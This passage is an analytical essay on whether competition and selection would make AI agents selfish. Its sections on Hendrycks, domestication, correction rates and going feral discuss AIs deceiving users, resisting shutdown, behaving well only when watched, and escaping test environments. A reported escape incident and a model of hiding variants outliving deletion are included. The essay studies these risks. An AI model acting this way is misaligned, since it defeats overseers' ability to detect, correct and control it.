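If this is right, evolution has rewarded animals for wanting food, sex and offspring because animals don't plan far ahead and can't give their children exact copies of their own values. An animal that likes to play can't decide to breed now so that its descendants can play in a million years. Advanced agents might be able to plan that far ahead and copy their values exactly, in which case selection would no longer favour any particular ultimate goal. Christiano, in a line Tomasik quotes, concludes that natural selection selects for patience.

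This is a good answer to the claim that competition must eliminate kindness or a love of art. It is less helpful for values that can't be postponed. If everyone puts off friendship, they lose the friendships they could have had while waiting, and an agent that plans to start being honest in a thousand years hardly values honesty. If the waiting agents are conscious, their lives matter too, and a great many of them could live before anyone begins to spend.

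The argument also depends on there being a time when spending is safe. If the frontier is limited, that time might come when there is nothing left to claim. But if neighbours can still attack, an agent that turns half its factories into concert halls may lose the rest. Every agent would then have to keep preparing for war and might never get to enjoy what it had saved.

Bostrom had already considered an economic version of the idea. Individuals in a free market might find the right balance between living well now and investing to live well later, so perhaps nobody needs to protect the good life from competition. He doubted this partly because property might not be secure. Powerful agents could seize it in a coup or, more subtly, get governments to pass laws in their favour. He also saw a problem for those who save for everyone's benefit. A million agents might all want the distant future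 to contain good lives, but each one's contribution would make almost no difference, so each might spend its money on something else.

### Can people copy an AI's strategy?

Christiano later applied this reasoning to people who have to compete with AIs. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses the assumption that whatever strategy an "unaligned" AI (one whose goals people don't share) uses to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use a corresponding strategy to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning power they can use later for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from a proof about certain board games, in which the first player could borrow any winning strategy available to the second.

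If the assumption holds, people and the AIs that serve them could start with 90 percent of the world's resources and expect to end up with about 90 percent of the influence. They wouldn't have to settle what a good future looks like before the competition begins, but they would need AIs that can plan as well as the unaligned ones and really are on their side.

In the comments on his post, Christiano explains that he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. He worries, for example, that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". Some strategies are also hard to copy. An AI that doesn't need food or air could threaten to release a plague, but people couldn't make the same threat.

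Most people also don't save for the distant future. Christiano accepts that this may give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage, but argues that it doesn't change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replies that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Suppose people start with 90 units of wealth and unaligned AIs with 10. If people set aside only a tenth of theirs for the long run, they have 9 units against the AIs' 10, and the AIs end up with more than half of the future even if they gain no further advantage.

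Dai also sees a conflict between obeying people and competing well. People may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and an AI that respects its users' wishes may have to respect their mistakes. Christiano answers that the AI could learn which resources are useful from an even smarter AI, and that its users would want it to gather those resources while leaving the users in control. This reasonably describes what such an AI should do, but the strategy-stealing assumption holds only if someone has built one.

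### Patience doesn't favour kindness

Tomasik accepts that some altruists could survive by being strategic. But he expects much of today's altruism to disappear, because it comes from emotions that evolved as by-products and lead people to help now. He also thinks altruism would remain a minority value, since companies and states can plan strategically too.

He is not convinced that caring about the very distant future is much of an advantage. Patient investors may earn more, but it is hard to see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace a rich company that plans carefully for the next ten years. Selfish agents can also be patient, because an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as an altruist to care what will happen in a million years.

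Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, extends this point to fanatics. Crawford uses the replicator equation, a standard description of how shares of a population change:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

Here $x_i$ is a group's share, $f_i$ its growth rate and $\bar f$ the average growth rate, so a group's share rises only while the group grows faster than average. In one example, people who care about the long run and share Christiano's values start at 1 percent of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2 percent and grow at 1.8, and everyone else grows at 1. The first group's share rises to just over 20 percent, because at first it competes mainly with people who don't plan ahead. Its share then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

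Crawford admits that a fanatical group probably wouldn't keep such an advantage indefinitely, but adds that Christiano's allies probably wouldn't either. The allies may be better at cooperating, but fanatics may be more willing to seize power. The example shows that removing short-sighted agents can help bad values as much as good ones. Even if selection doesn't favor any ultimate values over others, which values survive depends on which patient agents are there at the start and how much they own.

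### Will values and competition decouple?

Patience is useful only if the agents still want the same things when the wait is over. If they can guarantee this, they can compete as fiercely as necessary without the competition changing what they ultimately want.

Software could plausibly do this better than people. Assadi notes that advanced AI systems need not age or die, that error correction could preserve complicated information about values, and that people might be able to reset a system whose goals had changed. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" in which an agent about to modify itself leaves behind a trusted copy that can reverse the change.

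Copying errors are probably the easiest problem to solve. Bostrom is more worried that learning, new abilities and new combinations of mental parts will change an agent's character in ways nobody can predict. Preventing this completely might require banning experiments and self-improvement, and he thinks such a "fossilized" society would be undesirable in itself. Tomasik adds that human values already change considerably without much evolutionary pressure.

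Even slow drift (change that selection doesn't direct) can undo the benefits of waiting. If 1 percent of the patient group's wealth passes to agents with other values each year, and none comes back, less than 1 percent of that wealth still serves the original values after 500 years. The group loses about as much ground as it would by spending a tenth of its earnings on music at 10 percent growth, but it gets no music in return. As Bostrom points out, an equally large flow in the other direction would offset these losses, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

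Agents can reduce drift by checking their successors carefully. If this lowers their growth rate by only 1 percent, they can keep doing it for a very long time without losing much ground, as the table shows. But testing a radically new kind of mind might take years, and competitors who care less about their successors' values could deploy theirs at once. Selection would then act on values after all, by favouring those competitors.

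This has a limit, because an agent whose successors have nothing in common with it has given its power to strangers. The most successful agents might therefore pass on many but not all of their values. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, yet some of their languages and laws spread much further than those of countries whose people stayed at home.

If this is how things go, an AI would struggle to protect human values through thousands of years of competition and redesign. An AI devoted to a single pointless goal would find it equally hard to preserve that goal, because it would have to check every successor just as strictly. Agents with a mixture of inherited and new values might then dominate, and people today could influence the initial mixture more easily than the eventual one.

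## Would natural selection make AI agents selfish?

An agent that spends a tenth of its income on music slowly falls behind its competitors and doesn't have to harm anyone. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects a worse outcome, in which competition gives the most influence to AI agents that deceive people, gather power and make themselves hard to switch off.

### Hendrycks's argument

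Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition among companies and armies may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if nobody intends it. Some developers may succeed in making generous AIs, but others will make less generous ones that outcompete them.

By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent's motives. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because a lioness without young cubs is ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males spare rivals' cubs would not last long. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense too, even if it has no intentions.

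Part of the conclusion follows from this broad definition alone, because any AI that spreads must do things that help it spread. It may spread simply by being good at what its customers want. The conclusion is alarming only if harmful traits help an AI spread, so the argument depends mostly on Hendrycks's examples of such traits.

In one example, some companies tell their AIs never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of AI may seldom break the law, but it will outcompete the first when doing so is profitable and safe. Another example compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that has become part of a company's daily operations. If the company wants to save money, it will probably switch off the first. Although no manager wanted AIs that are hard to remove, such decisions would favour them when repeated across thousands of companies.

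The premise about competition is largely a prediction about how managers will behave. Hendrycks supposes that people will check an AI's decisions carefully at first. After months without a mistake, the checks will begin to look like a waste of money, and companies that keep paying for them will fall behind. He also points out that IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas the systems that replaced such programs learned for themselves and are much harder to understand. This history is good evidence that developers will give up some understanding for better performance, but weaker evidence that they will tolerate disobedience, which usually makes a product worse.

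### Kinship and reciprocity

Animals are not always selfish. Vampire bats, for example, give blood to group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks considers the main explanations for such behaviour and argues that none of them would protect humans from AIs.

One is kin selection, which biologists usually summarise by Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping spreads if

$$rb>c,$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, $c$ is the cost to the helper, and $r$ is their relatedness, roughly how much likelier than average the recipient is to carry the same gene. Between an AI and a human, $r$ is about zero, so no benefit to the human would be large enough. Between two exact copies of one AI it is about one, and helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Kin selection could therefore make AIs generous to each other and leave them indifferent to us. Hendrycks notes that we are far more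 closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

Reciprocity works between strangers, but only while each has something to offer the other. People seldom cooperate with ravens, and AIs much more capable than people might have as little reason to cooperate with us. Competition between groups wouldn't favor cooperation with us either if AI-only groups did better than groups that included humans. Hendrycks also doubts that intelligent AIs would reason their way to kindness. That would require moral truths that reason can discover and that are good for humans, and the AIs would have to act on them. An AI that wanted to maximize pleasure in the world, for example, might decide that humans take up too much room.

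These arguments explain why selection wouldn't make AIs care about humans they no longer need. The arguments matter much less while people decide which AIs to copy, because pleasing people is then the best way for an AI to spread. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a more permanent dependence, suggested by the biologist Paul Rainey and his colleague Hochberg, in which humans and AI might one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", like the two microbes that merged to form the first complex cells. AIs that could reproduce only when humans did would have a strong reason not to ruin them. The idea is speculative, though, and it would apply only if AIs couldn't reproduce alone.

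### Breeding is also selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of selection, and they base their comparison with domestication on this objection. His three conditions for natural selection apply equally to a farmer choosing which bull to breed from and to lions on the savannah. But the evidence that selection makes animals selfish comes mostly from animals in the wild. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from reproducing.

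Boudry and Friederich argue that the result of domesticating AIs depends on what the breeders want, and they see no reason why most breeders would want an AI that puts its own survival first. They do not say that domesticated AIs would be safe. Some breeders have wanted vicious dogs, and an army may want an AI that is good at killing.

Competition among the breeders need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power has also become safer, although some early critics predicted that competing suppliers would neglect safety. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its makers don't fully understand how it works. But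 plant and animal breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics, despite occasional accidents such as poisonous potatoes.

The comparison with dog breeding seems to answer the argument in its general form. Selection doesn't by itself imply that AIs will become selfish, any more than it implies that dogs will become wolves. The comparison leaves open whether AI's breeders will get the traits they want, and whether they will keep control of the selection.

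Boudry and Friederich add that even AIs that redesigned themselves would choose with foresight, so they would not be subject to blind selection either. That is probably true but not very comforting. Lo and Zhao model agents that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them, and keep the best. Generating more variants leads to good behaviour sooner if the agents evaluate them by the right standard, but if the standard is wrong, it leads to the wrong behaviour sooner while measured performance keeps improving. Selection on actual results can eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly. In their model, however, "correct" means growing as fast as possible, which people outside the model might not choose.

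### Does the market want docility or the look of it?

Customers often can't tell whether an AI's advice is good, though they can tell when an airline keeps crashing. Hendrycks lists "only appearing useful" among the traits likely to help an AI spread. He explains that training could encourage this trait because people reward a model for answers they believe are right, including ones that repeat their own mistakes. A company that follows its customers' ratings may end up with an AI that flatters them.

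*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) tests a simple version of this in a simulated population of models, each with a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a score on a safety test and a true value to the world, and models with better test scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. If test scores and true value are unrelated, about a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raises this to about 35 percent. If the two match perfectly, the deceptive beliefs disappear. Selecting more strictly by test score mostly makes the population settle sooner and has little effect on where it ends up. In later versions with random changes to the models, deception fell significantly only when the tests kept changing and the evaluators kept getting better at telling good from bad.

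The simulation shows why "companies select for safe AI" is an incomplete answer, since companies can select only for what they measure. It provides no evidence about how well real safety tests predict real behaviour.

Müller and colleagues objected that people can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders had the same problem for thousands of years, knowing only how an animal looked and behaved, and still got docile dogs.

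But a dog's owner sees it tired, hungry, frightened and alone with children, for years, before deciding whether to breed from it, and the dog doesn't know that the owner is deciding. A company may test an AI for a few weeks before releasing millions of copies into situations the testers never thought of. If the AI does something disastrous once in a million tasks, it has a 99.9 percent chance of passing a test of a thousand tasks. If it performs ten million tasks a day after release, it will cause about ten disasters daily.

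An AI might also behave well because it notices that it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument is circular, because an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. For natural selection to make AIs selfish, they say, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish in each of many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect this.

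Selection could preserve selfishness in AI agents even if it did not create it. If training happens to produce a few AIs that behave well only when someone is watching, testers will discard the ones they catch and keep the rest. Boudry thinks that current language models only appear to deceive, because they are continuing the kinds of stories they were trained on, and because deceiving people does nothing for their own future. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he adds that companies respond to such behaviour by training it away, and that models now score better on alignment tests. The better scores are encouraging, but models would also score better if they were just learning to pass the tests, so the scores alone can't settle the matter.

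More simply, what buyers want from AI can differ from what is good for people. Buyers want an AI that obeys them, and buyers include scammers and platforms that want their users to keep scrolling. Boudry says that this kind of harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution, much as the harm from addictive cigarettes comes from tobacco companies. The distinction matters because governments can fine a tobacco company, though it matters less to the people who get scammed.

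### How much correction is enough?

The Price equation shows how good the breeders' eyesight has to be. Suppose a share $p$ of agents defer to their owners and leave one copy each, while the others leave $1+s$ copies. Developers find a fraction $r$ of the others' copies and retrain them to defer. The share that defers then changes in one generation by

$$\Delta p=-\frac{p(1-p)s}{1+(1-p)s}+\frac{r(1-p)(1+s)}{1+(1-p)s}.$$

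The negative term is selection, and its magnitude is largest when both types are common. The positive term is transmission, which here comes entirely from retraining.

In the example of agents that ask before they spend money, $p$ is one half and $s$ is 0.2, and retraining one in twelve of the other type's copies was enough to keep the deferential share from falling. Without retraining, that share would drop to about 14 percent in ten generations.

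To hold the share steady, developers have to catch a fraction $r=ps/(1+s)$ of the other type's copies. Keeping 99 percent of agents deferential means catching about one in six. This is a higher fraction than one in twelve, but there are so few of those copies that developers retrain only 0.2 percent of all agents. A mostly deferential population therefore takes little retraining to maintain, provided developers can tell which agents aren't deferential.

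Suppose also that 1 percent of the deferential agents' copies stop deferring in each generation, as a side effect of other training. If developers catch half of the non-deferential agents' copies, those agents settle at about 2 percent of the population. If developers catch only a tenth, they settle at about 46 percent. The critical catch rate is again about one in six, because at that rate retraining removes the extra copies as fast as the agents make them.

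An agent that openly ignores its owner is easy to catch, but one that does so only when nobody is looking might escape detection nine times out of ten. It would then spread even while developers were eliminating the open kind. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), which also separates selection from transmission, shows that a population can exceed a safety limit through selection alone, without any individual agent changing its behaviour.

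### If copies are exact, what is there to select?

Natural selection might not apply to software, because it needs variation and computers can copy a file perfectly. When an animal or plant cell copies its DNA, it generally gets at most about one letter in ten billion wrong, and evolution depends on such mistakes. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say what would take their place in AI. It could be copying errors or changes that designers make on purpose, which might be small adjustments or complete redesigns.

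A trait that is already losing keeps getting rarer even when every copy is exact, as the deferential agents do in the example without retraining. But once a single type has won, selection stops, because exact copying produces no new variants. Animals evolved claws and camouflage through many small improvements, each of which began with a new variant. A population of identical files, copied exactly, would never build up such complex traits.

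Bostrom answered that even minds that could be copied perfectly would go on learning, acquiring upgrades and swapping modules, which would produce new variants. Current AI fits this description well, since developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools. An owner could prevent an agent from changing, but it would soon be out of date.

Boudry and Friederich object more subtly that natural selection "loses traction" as AI lineages tangle. AI developers constantly borrow ideas from each other and sometimes start again from scratch, so AIs don't have neat family trees. This makes it harder to say which AI is descended from which, but a trait can spread without one. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, and resistance spreads faster because of it. Similarly, if one company finds that a pushier sales agent earns more, its rivals can copy the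 pushiness without copying the rest of the agent.

Designers' foresight matters more here than the mixing of lineages. A random mutation is as likely to make an animal fierce as gentle, whereas a designer can aim for gentleness. Whether the designer succeeds again depends on how good the tests are.

### Evolvable AI and going feral

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with farm animals fails for another reason, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Breeders selected animals for traits, such as higher milk yield, that had no effect on people's ability to control the animals' reproduction. But AI developers select for intelligence, and people can control cows mainly because people are more intelligent.

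Boudry replies that programmers have been selecting chess programs for better play for decades, and that these programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This shows that a program can become more capable without becoming ambitious. But a chess program can't write an email or break into a server, so it would be easy to control even if it were ambitious. The biologists' argument is better as a warning about consequences. If an AI did acquire unwanted aims for some other reason, its intelligence would make those aims harder to detect and correct.

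*Evolvable AI*, as Boudry quotes it, also objects that there is no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. This "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that husbandry has always had many breeders. Thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the crops and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. He argues that such varied preferences make AIs less likely to converge on one selfish type. His point holds where preferences differ, but nearly every user wants an agent that gets more done, and the traits that worry Hendrycks, such as acquiring resources and ignoring inconvenient rules, are supposed to help with almost any task.

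Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that AIs which competed and reproduced without human supervision could become a grave danger. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. In Tierra, a research program run in a closed environment, small pieces of software copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time with no human choosing among them. Parasites soon evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. Boudry counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding, even though its agents rewrite their own code, because its designers choose the programming tests that largely decide which agents reproduce.

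It is harder to judge how close AI is to going feral. Müller's group cites self-copying systems, and a reader of Boudry's essay mentions a more recent incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An escape like this is serious, but AI would become feral only if the escaped systems kept making copies that differed from each other in ways that affected which of them survived.

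If this did happen, partly effective countermeasures could make the problem worse. Suppose every escaped AI makes 20 copies a week, and defenders then delete 99 percent of the ordinary AIs but only 90 percent of a variant that is good at hiding. Each week, the ordinary AIs shrink to a fifth of their number, while the hiding variant doubles. If the variant starts as one in 10,000 of the AIs, it makes up about half of them after four weeks. Müller and his co-authors compare this to antibiotics producing resistant bacteria, and conclude that people must keep complete control of AI reproduction.

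Boudry, who also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, expects that some will eventually get loose. He doesn't think this would be the end of the world, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and the long struggle between computer viruses and antivirus software has never led to a true catastrophe. But most computer viruses don't evolve, which weakens the comparison. *The Selfish Machine?*, which he wrote with Friederich, gives them as an example of things that reproduce without any source of variation. Boudry proposes having docile AIs hunt down the feral ones, which would work only if the docile AIs were as docile as they seemed.

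## Can competition itself produce cooperation and recognisable values?

Natural selection has produced many parasites, but it has also produced people who love their friends and feel guilty when they cheat. If harsh competition produced these traits in humans, it might also produce them in AI agents. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued this in a talk in San Diego in December 2025 that appeared online the following month.

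Millidge responds to Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, which implies that agents under enough competitive pressure will give up everything that doesn't help them compete. He thinks something must be wrong with this, because our ancestors evolved under that kind of pressure and still developed the values we now want to protect. He concludes that competition need not make all agents alike, and that it often makes them cooperate in ways we would recognise.

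### Why one plankton doesn't replace the rest

Thousands of species of phytoplankton, the plankton that live on sunlight, share the top few metres of the ocean, as Sidik writes in *Why Are There So Many Kinds of Phytoplankton?* Their coexistence is puzzling because they live close to subsistence in water that is much the same everywhere. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, if several species need the same scarce things in the same place, the best competitor should eventually be the only one left. The ecologist G. E. Hutchinson made this puzzle famous in *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961).

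Millidge gives several reasons why this often doesn't happen. Most abilities have diminishing returns, and every organism has limited energy. An organism that spends all of it on catching light will be bad at something else, which leaves room for specialists.

Species also create opportunities for each other, which biologists call niche construction. Hutchinson describes algae that need vitamins they can't make and get them from other algae that make more than they need. Even if the dependent species is more efficient, it can't eliminate its supplier without starving.

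Under frequency-dependent selection, a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. A species that becomes very common is a good target for predators and parasites, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads. The same could happen in a market. Suppose dishonest sales agents grow 10 percentage points a year faster than honest ones while they are rare, but lose half a point of this advantage for every 1 percent of the market they hold, because customers become warier. If $x$ is their share, their advantage in growth is

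$$f_{\text{dishonest}}-f_{\text{honest}}=0.10-0.5x,$$

which is zero when $x$ is 20 percent. Below that share they gain ground and above it they lose ground, so both kinds survive indefinitely. Frequency dependence therefore protects variety, but it protects the swindlers as well as the honest agents.

Plankton are also weaker evidence for Millidge's argument than they first appear. Hutchinson accepted that predators and shared vitamins could help a few species coexist, but doubted that they could explain how dozens do. He thought that changing conditions usually interrupt competition before one species wins. If a species takes about as long to replace another as the seasons take to change, the conditions that favoured it will be gone before it has finished. Bacteria in a laboratory breed so fast that one strain can replace another before conditions change.

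This explanation has problems too. Hutchinson pointed out that constantly changing conditions should often wipe out species by chance, yet the same few diatoms lived together in a Connecticut pond for centuries or longer. *Co-existence in phytoplankton* notes that, in current theory, species need different niches to coexist even with repeated disturbances. Still, if Hutchinson was even partly right, the variety among AI agents may last only as long as new models and tools keep changing their circumstances.

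### When does cooperation pay?

A varied population can still be vicious, so Millidge needs a separate argument for cooperation. He relies on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of agents who can gain by cheating each other. Two agents trade, and each can deliver what it promised or cheat. If both deliver, each gets $R=3$. If both cheat, each gets $P=1$. If only one cheats, the cheater gets $T=5$ and the other gets nothing.

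In a single trade, an agent does better by cheating, whatever the other agent does. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* explain why repeating the trade a fixed number of times doesn't prevent cheating. Both agents will cheat in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Cooperation becomes possible if there is always some probability $\delta$ of another round. Suppose each agent delivers until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. An agent that always delivers can expect $R/(1-\delta)$ in total. One that cheats now gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Delivering is at least as good if

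$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}=\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5.$$

With a 90 percent chance of another round, an honest agent can expect a total payoff of 30 and a cheat only 14. If the chance is 20 percent, the cheat can expect 5.25 and the honest agent only 3.75.

Cooperation is not always the best strategy when agents meet repeatedly, although Millidge says it is. The notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* point out that cheating in every round is also an equilibrium, since neither agent can gain by being the only honest one. Unfair bargains can be stable too. At 90 percent, a strong agent could cheat openly in every third round while a weak one always cooperates. The weak agent would average 2 points a round, more than the 1 it would get if both always cheated.

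The outcome agents reach depends partly on what they expect of each other. Suppose an agent must choose between always cheating and delivering until the other cheats. If $\delta$ is exactly 0.5, it should deliver only if it is certain the other will too. At 0.6 it needs a 50 percent chance that the other will deliver, and at 0.9 a 6 percent chance is enough. In experiments with people, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found cooperation more likely where it could be an equilibrium, but that condition did not guarantee it. Talking first also matters. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derived a different threshold for players who can communicate before they choose, and found that it helped predict what people did in the laboratory.

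Cooperation and variety can depend on opposite conditions. Rare plankton survive because being rare helps them, whereas honest traders who meet partners at random do badly if they are too rare. At 90 percent, honest traders need to make up about 6 percent of the population before honesty works better than cheating. They tend to take over above that level and disappear below it, so the values that AI agents start with could matter a great deal.

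### From cooperation to kindness

Millidge thinks many human values began as ways to make cooperation work. A group whose members help each other can defeat people who fight alone, so selection favoured affection and loyalty. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Play and curiosity help animals learn. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice, duty and charity, and taught them to children. Because other animals also show affection and play, Millidge suspects a society of AIs might develop something similar.

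Much depends on whether individuals or groups are competing. *Darwin's Visible Hand* (Wilson, Snower and colleagues, 2026) begins with an experiment that the geneticist William Muir ran on chickens in the 1990s. A breeder who picks the best layer in each cage may be picking a bully that keeps the other hens from laying. Muir instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages. After a few generations, far fewer hens died and the cages produced many more eggs.

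Competition between groups doesn't always produce such pleasant results. In *Studies on Slack* (2020), Alexander describes scientists who selected for small populations of insects, hoping that the insects would have fewer young. Instead, he says, they became cannibals. A reader who checked the original 1976 study, which used flour beetles, found that cannibalism was only one of several ways the beetles had evolved to keep their populations small. Some populations ate more of their young, but others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs.

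Hanson has a darker view of how humans became clever. Early humans used norms against violence and bragging to keep the peace, but he argues that selection most strongly favoured people who could break these norms without getting caught. They got ahead by appearing to serve the group while secretly plotting with allies. Later, he says, war drove most cultural change among farmers, and capitalism has driven most of it since. He therefore thinks moral talk often hides competition.

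Hanson mostly asserts this history without measuring it. He counts capitalism as norm-breaking largely because many people disapprove of it, although most trade is legal and benefits both sides. One of his readers asked why psychopaths are so rare if wickedness is so useful. Frequency dependence may explain this, since a cheat does best when nearly everyone else is trusting. Still, if Hanson is partly right, competition made people good at faking kindness as well as kind.

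### Would AI agents meet the conditions?

Millidge doesn't expect cooperation to evolve everywhere. He lists conditions that helped to produce human values, and AI agents could fail several of them.

One condition for cooperation is that agents have roughly similar power. An agent stronger than all the others combined doesn't need anyone's cooperation, but an agent that is only stronger than each of them separately may still need it. If one AI holds 30 percent of all resources and seven others hold 10 percent each, any four of the seven can together outweigh it. But software can multiply quickly, so a lead could grow before the others unite.

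Agents also need something to gain from each other. Humans want many different things at different times, which makes trade easy. An AI that wants only paper clips and one that wants only staplers both need steel, and the other cannot use any steel that one takes. They would still do better to divide the steel than to fight over it, but they would have less reason to become friends.

Remembering past deals seems easy for AI agents, since software can keep a perfect record of them, but recognising who made them may be harder. Reputation works only if something ties an agent to its past. If an owner can close an agent's account after each fraud and open another under a new name, its victims won't know they are dealing with the same agent. The chance that a victim will meet and recognise the cheat again could then fall below one half, even if the agent runs forever.

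Values such as honour and trustworthiness also exist because people can deceive each other. AIs might be able to read each other's code and thoughts so well that betrayal becomes impossible. They might also merge, leaving fewer separate agents that could betray each other. Millidge thinks such a world could be extremely cooperative, but these values would serve little purpose there.

The last condition is limited computing power. Millidge regards rules such as "do not steal" as shortcuts for people who can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could work them out might still almost never steal, but only because stealing would almost never benefit it.

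One critic of the talk replied that this wouldn't take a superintelligence. Children learn to ask their parents for lifts, and they drop the habit as soon as it stops being useful. An agent that cooperates out of habit would do the same. A real friend cares about you for your own sake. Evolution gave humans such feelings, and we can't simply switch them off when they work against our interests. AI developers may be able to switch them off in their agents, which makes the human precedent less reassuring.

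### Who would be included?

Cooperation among AIs could leave humans out, much as Hendrycks feared when he compared our position with that of cows. Some critics also worry that agents that copy themselves quickly could easily exploit us if they don't share our habit of keeping promises even when it harms us. Millidge hopes to connect people's brains directly to the AI economy so that they can keep up, but critics doubt that humans would survive long enough to join.

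The AIs in a society might also feel nothing, like the mindless outsourcers in Bostrom's economy. One critic pointed out that corporations already have reputations and make agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. Such a world would fail the welfare standard even if all its contracts were fair.

Even if AIs had feelings, those feelings might not be much like ours. A crab's leg and a mouse's leg both evolved for walking, but they look very different. Another intelligent, social, tool-using species might have evolved instincts as different from ours as those legs are from each other. Evolution may need some way to make animals cooperate, but it may not have to be friendship as we know it.

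Critics compared Millidge's argument to a suggestion by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber that an AI rewarded for finding simpler descriptions of what it sees would do science and create art. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI could earn far more reward than it would from making art by encrypting a long string of zeros and then revealing the key, which suddenly makes the data very simple to describe. Love and play may similarly help agents compete without being the best way to do it, especially for agents that can copy themselves.

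Millidge accepted much of this. He replied that competition doesn't always produce goodness, although it did in human evolution, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. His argument works better as a reason to expect some existing values to survive. Language models learn ideas of fairness and kindness from human writing, so these ideas don't have to evolve again. If most AIs begin with such values, they can join forces against the few that don't. But this depends on people giving them good values at the start, and on competition not changing those values later.

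### Does value need slack?

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander treated slack as room for things that don't help anyone compete. *Studies on Slack* adds that slack can also produce better competitors. He imagines a planet of blind animals that can evolve eyes only in three steps. Each step makes an animal need 1 percent more food, and none helps until all three are complete. If the first step means 1 percent fewer offspring and the next mutation takes 500 generations to appear, the ratio of animals with the first step to their rivals will have fallen to 0.7 percent of its original value. Under perfect competition, eyes never evolve. If competition is weaker and luck matters more, some of these animals may last long enough to take the next step.

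Alexander finds the same pattern in business. After the Second World War, Japanese tariffs protected Toyota from American carmakers while it developed a more efficient way to build cars. Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone monopoly, could afford research that might not pay off for decades. But Toyota's methods would not have spread without some competition.

No individual can safely choose to compete less, but a group can sometimes make a rule that protects everyone in it. A university can give researchers tenure, for example, and may outdo its rivals if those researchers use the time well. Competition between groups could therefore preserve some slack, but only slack that eventually helps the group compete. A company might give its AI agents time to explore new ideas, but it would have no competitive reason to give them time for music they enjoy.

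In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) makes a related case for inefficiency. Competitors tend to pursue measures that are easy to track, such as sales or citations, which gradually removes the variety they need to adapt later. Tan sees this in popular culture, universities and cities. Tan interprets these cases rather than testing the claim, but the argument fits Alexander's view that too much competition can make competitors worse.

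A reader of Alexander's essay objected that slack doesn't provide a direction. Real evolution has hundreds of thousands of possible directions at each step, and nearly all lead nowhere useful. Partial eyes matter because even slightly better sight pushes evolution towards complete eyes. Without such a push, a species could have unlimited time and never evolve them.

Millidge similarly expects slack to mostly make values drift, usually toward things we wouldn't value, because there are far more ways to get worse than better. Another critic agrees that slack doesn't reliably produce goodness, but says that competition doesn't either.

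The disagreement is easier to judge if we ask what the slack applies to. A musician with a free evening plays music rather than doing something at random, because she already cares about music and spare resources let her act on that. But if nothing corrects changes in what musicians care about, their values may drift over many generations.

An AI with good values and secure savings might have the slack to spend those savings as it liked without its values drifting, because error correction could protect them from accidental changes. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* adds that people could preserve entire minds and ask them to judge later choices.

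### Can cultures drift too far?

Hanson worries more about the second kind of slack. Since 2024 he has argued that humanity's shared values are drifting because selection among cultures has become too weak. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says cultures need enough variety and selection to keep up with environmental change and internal drift.

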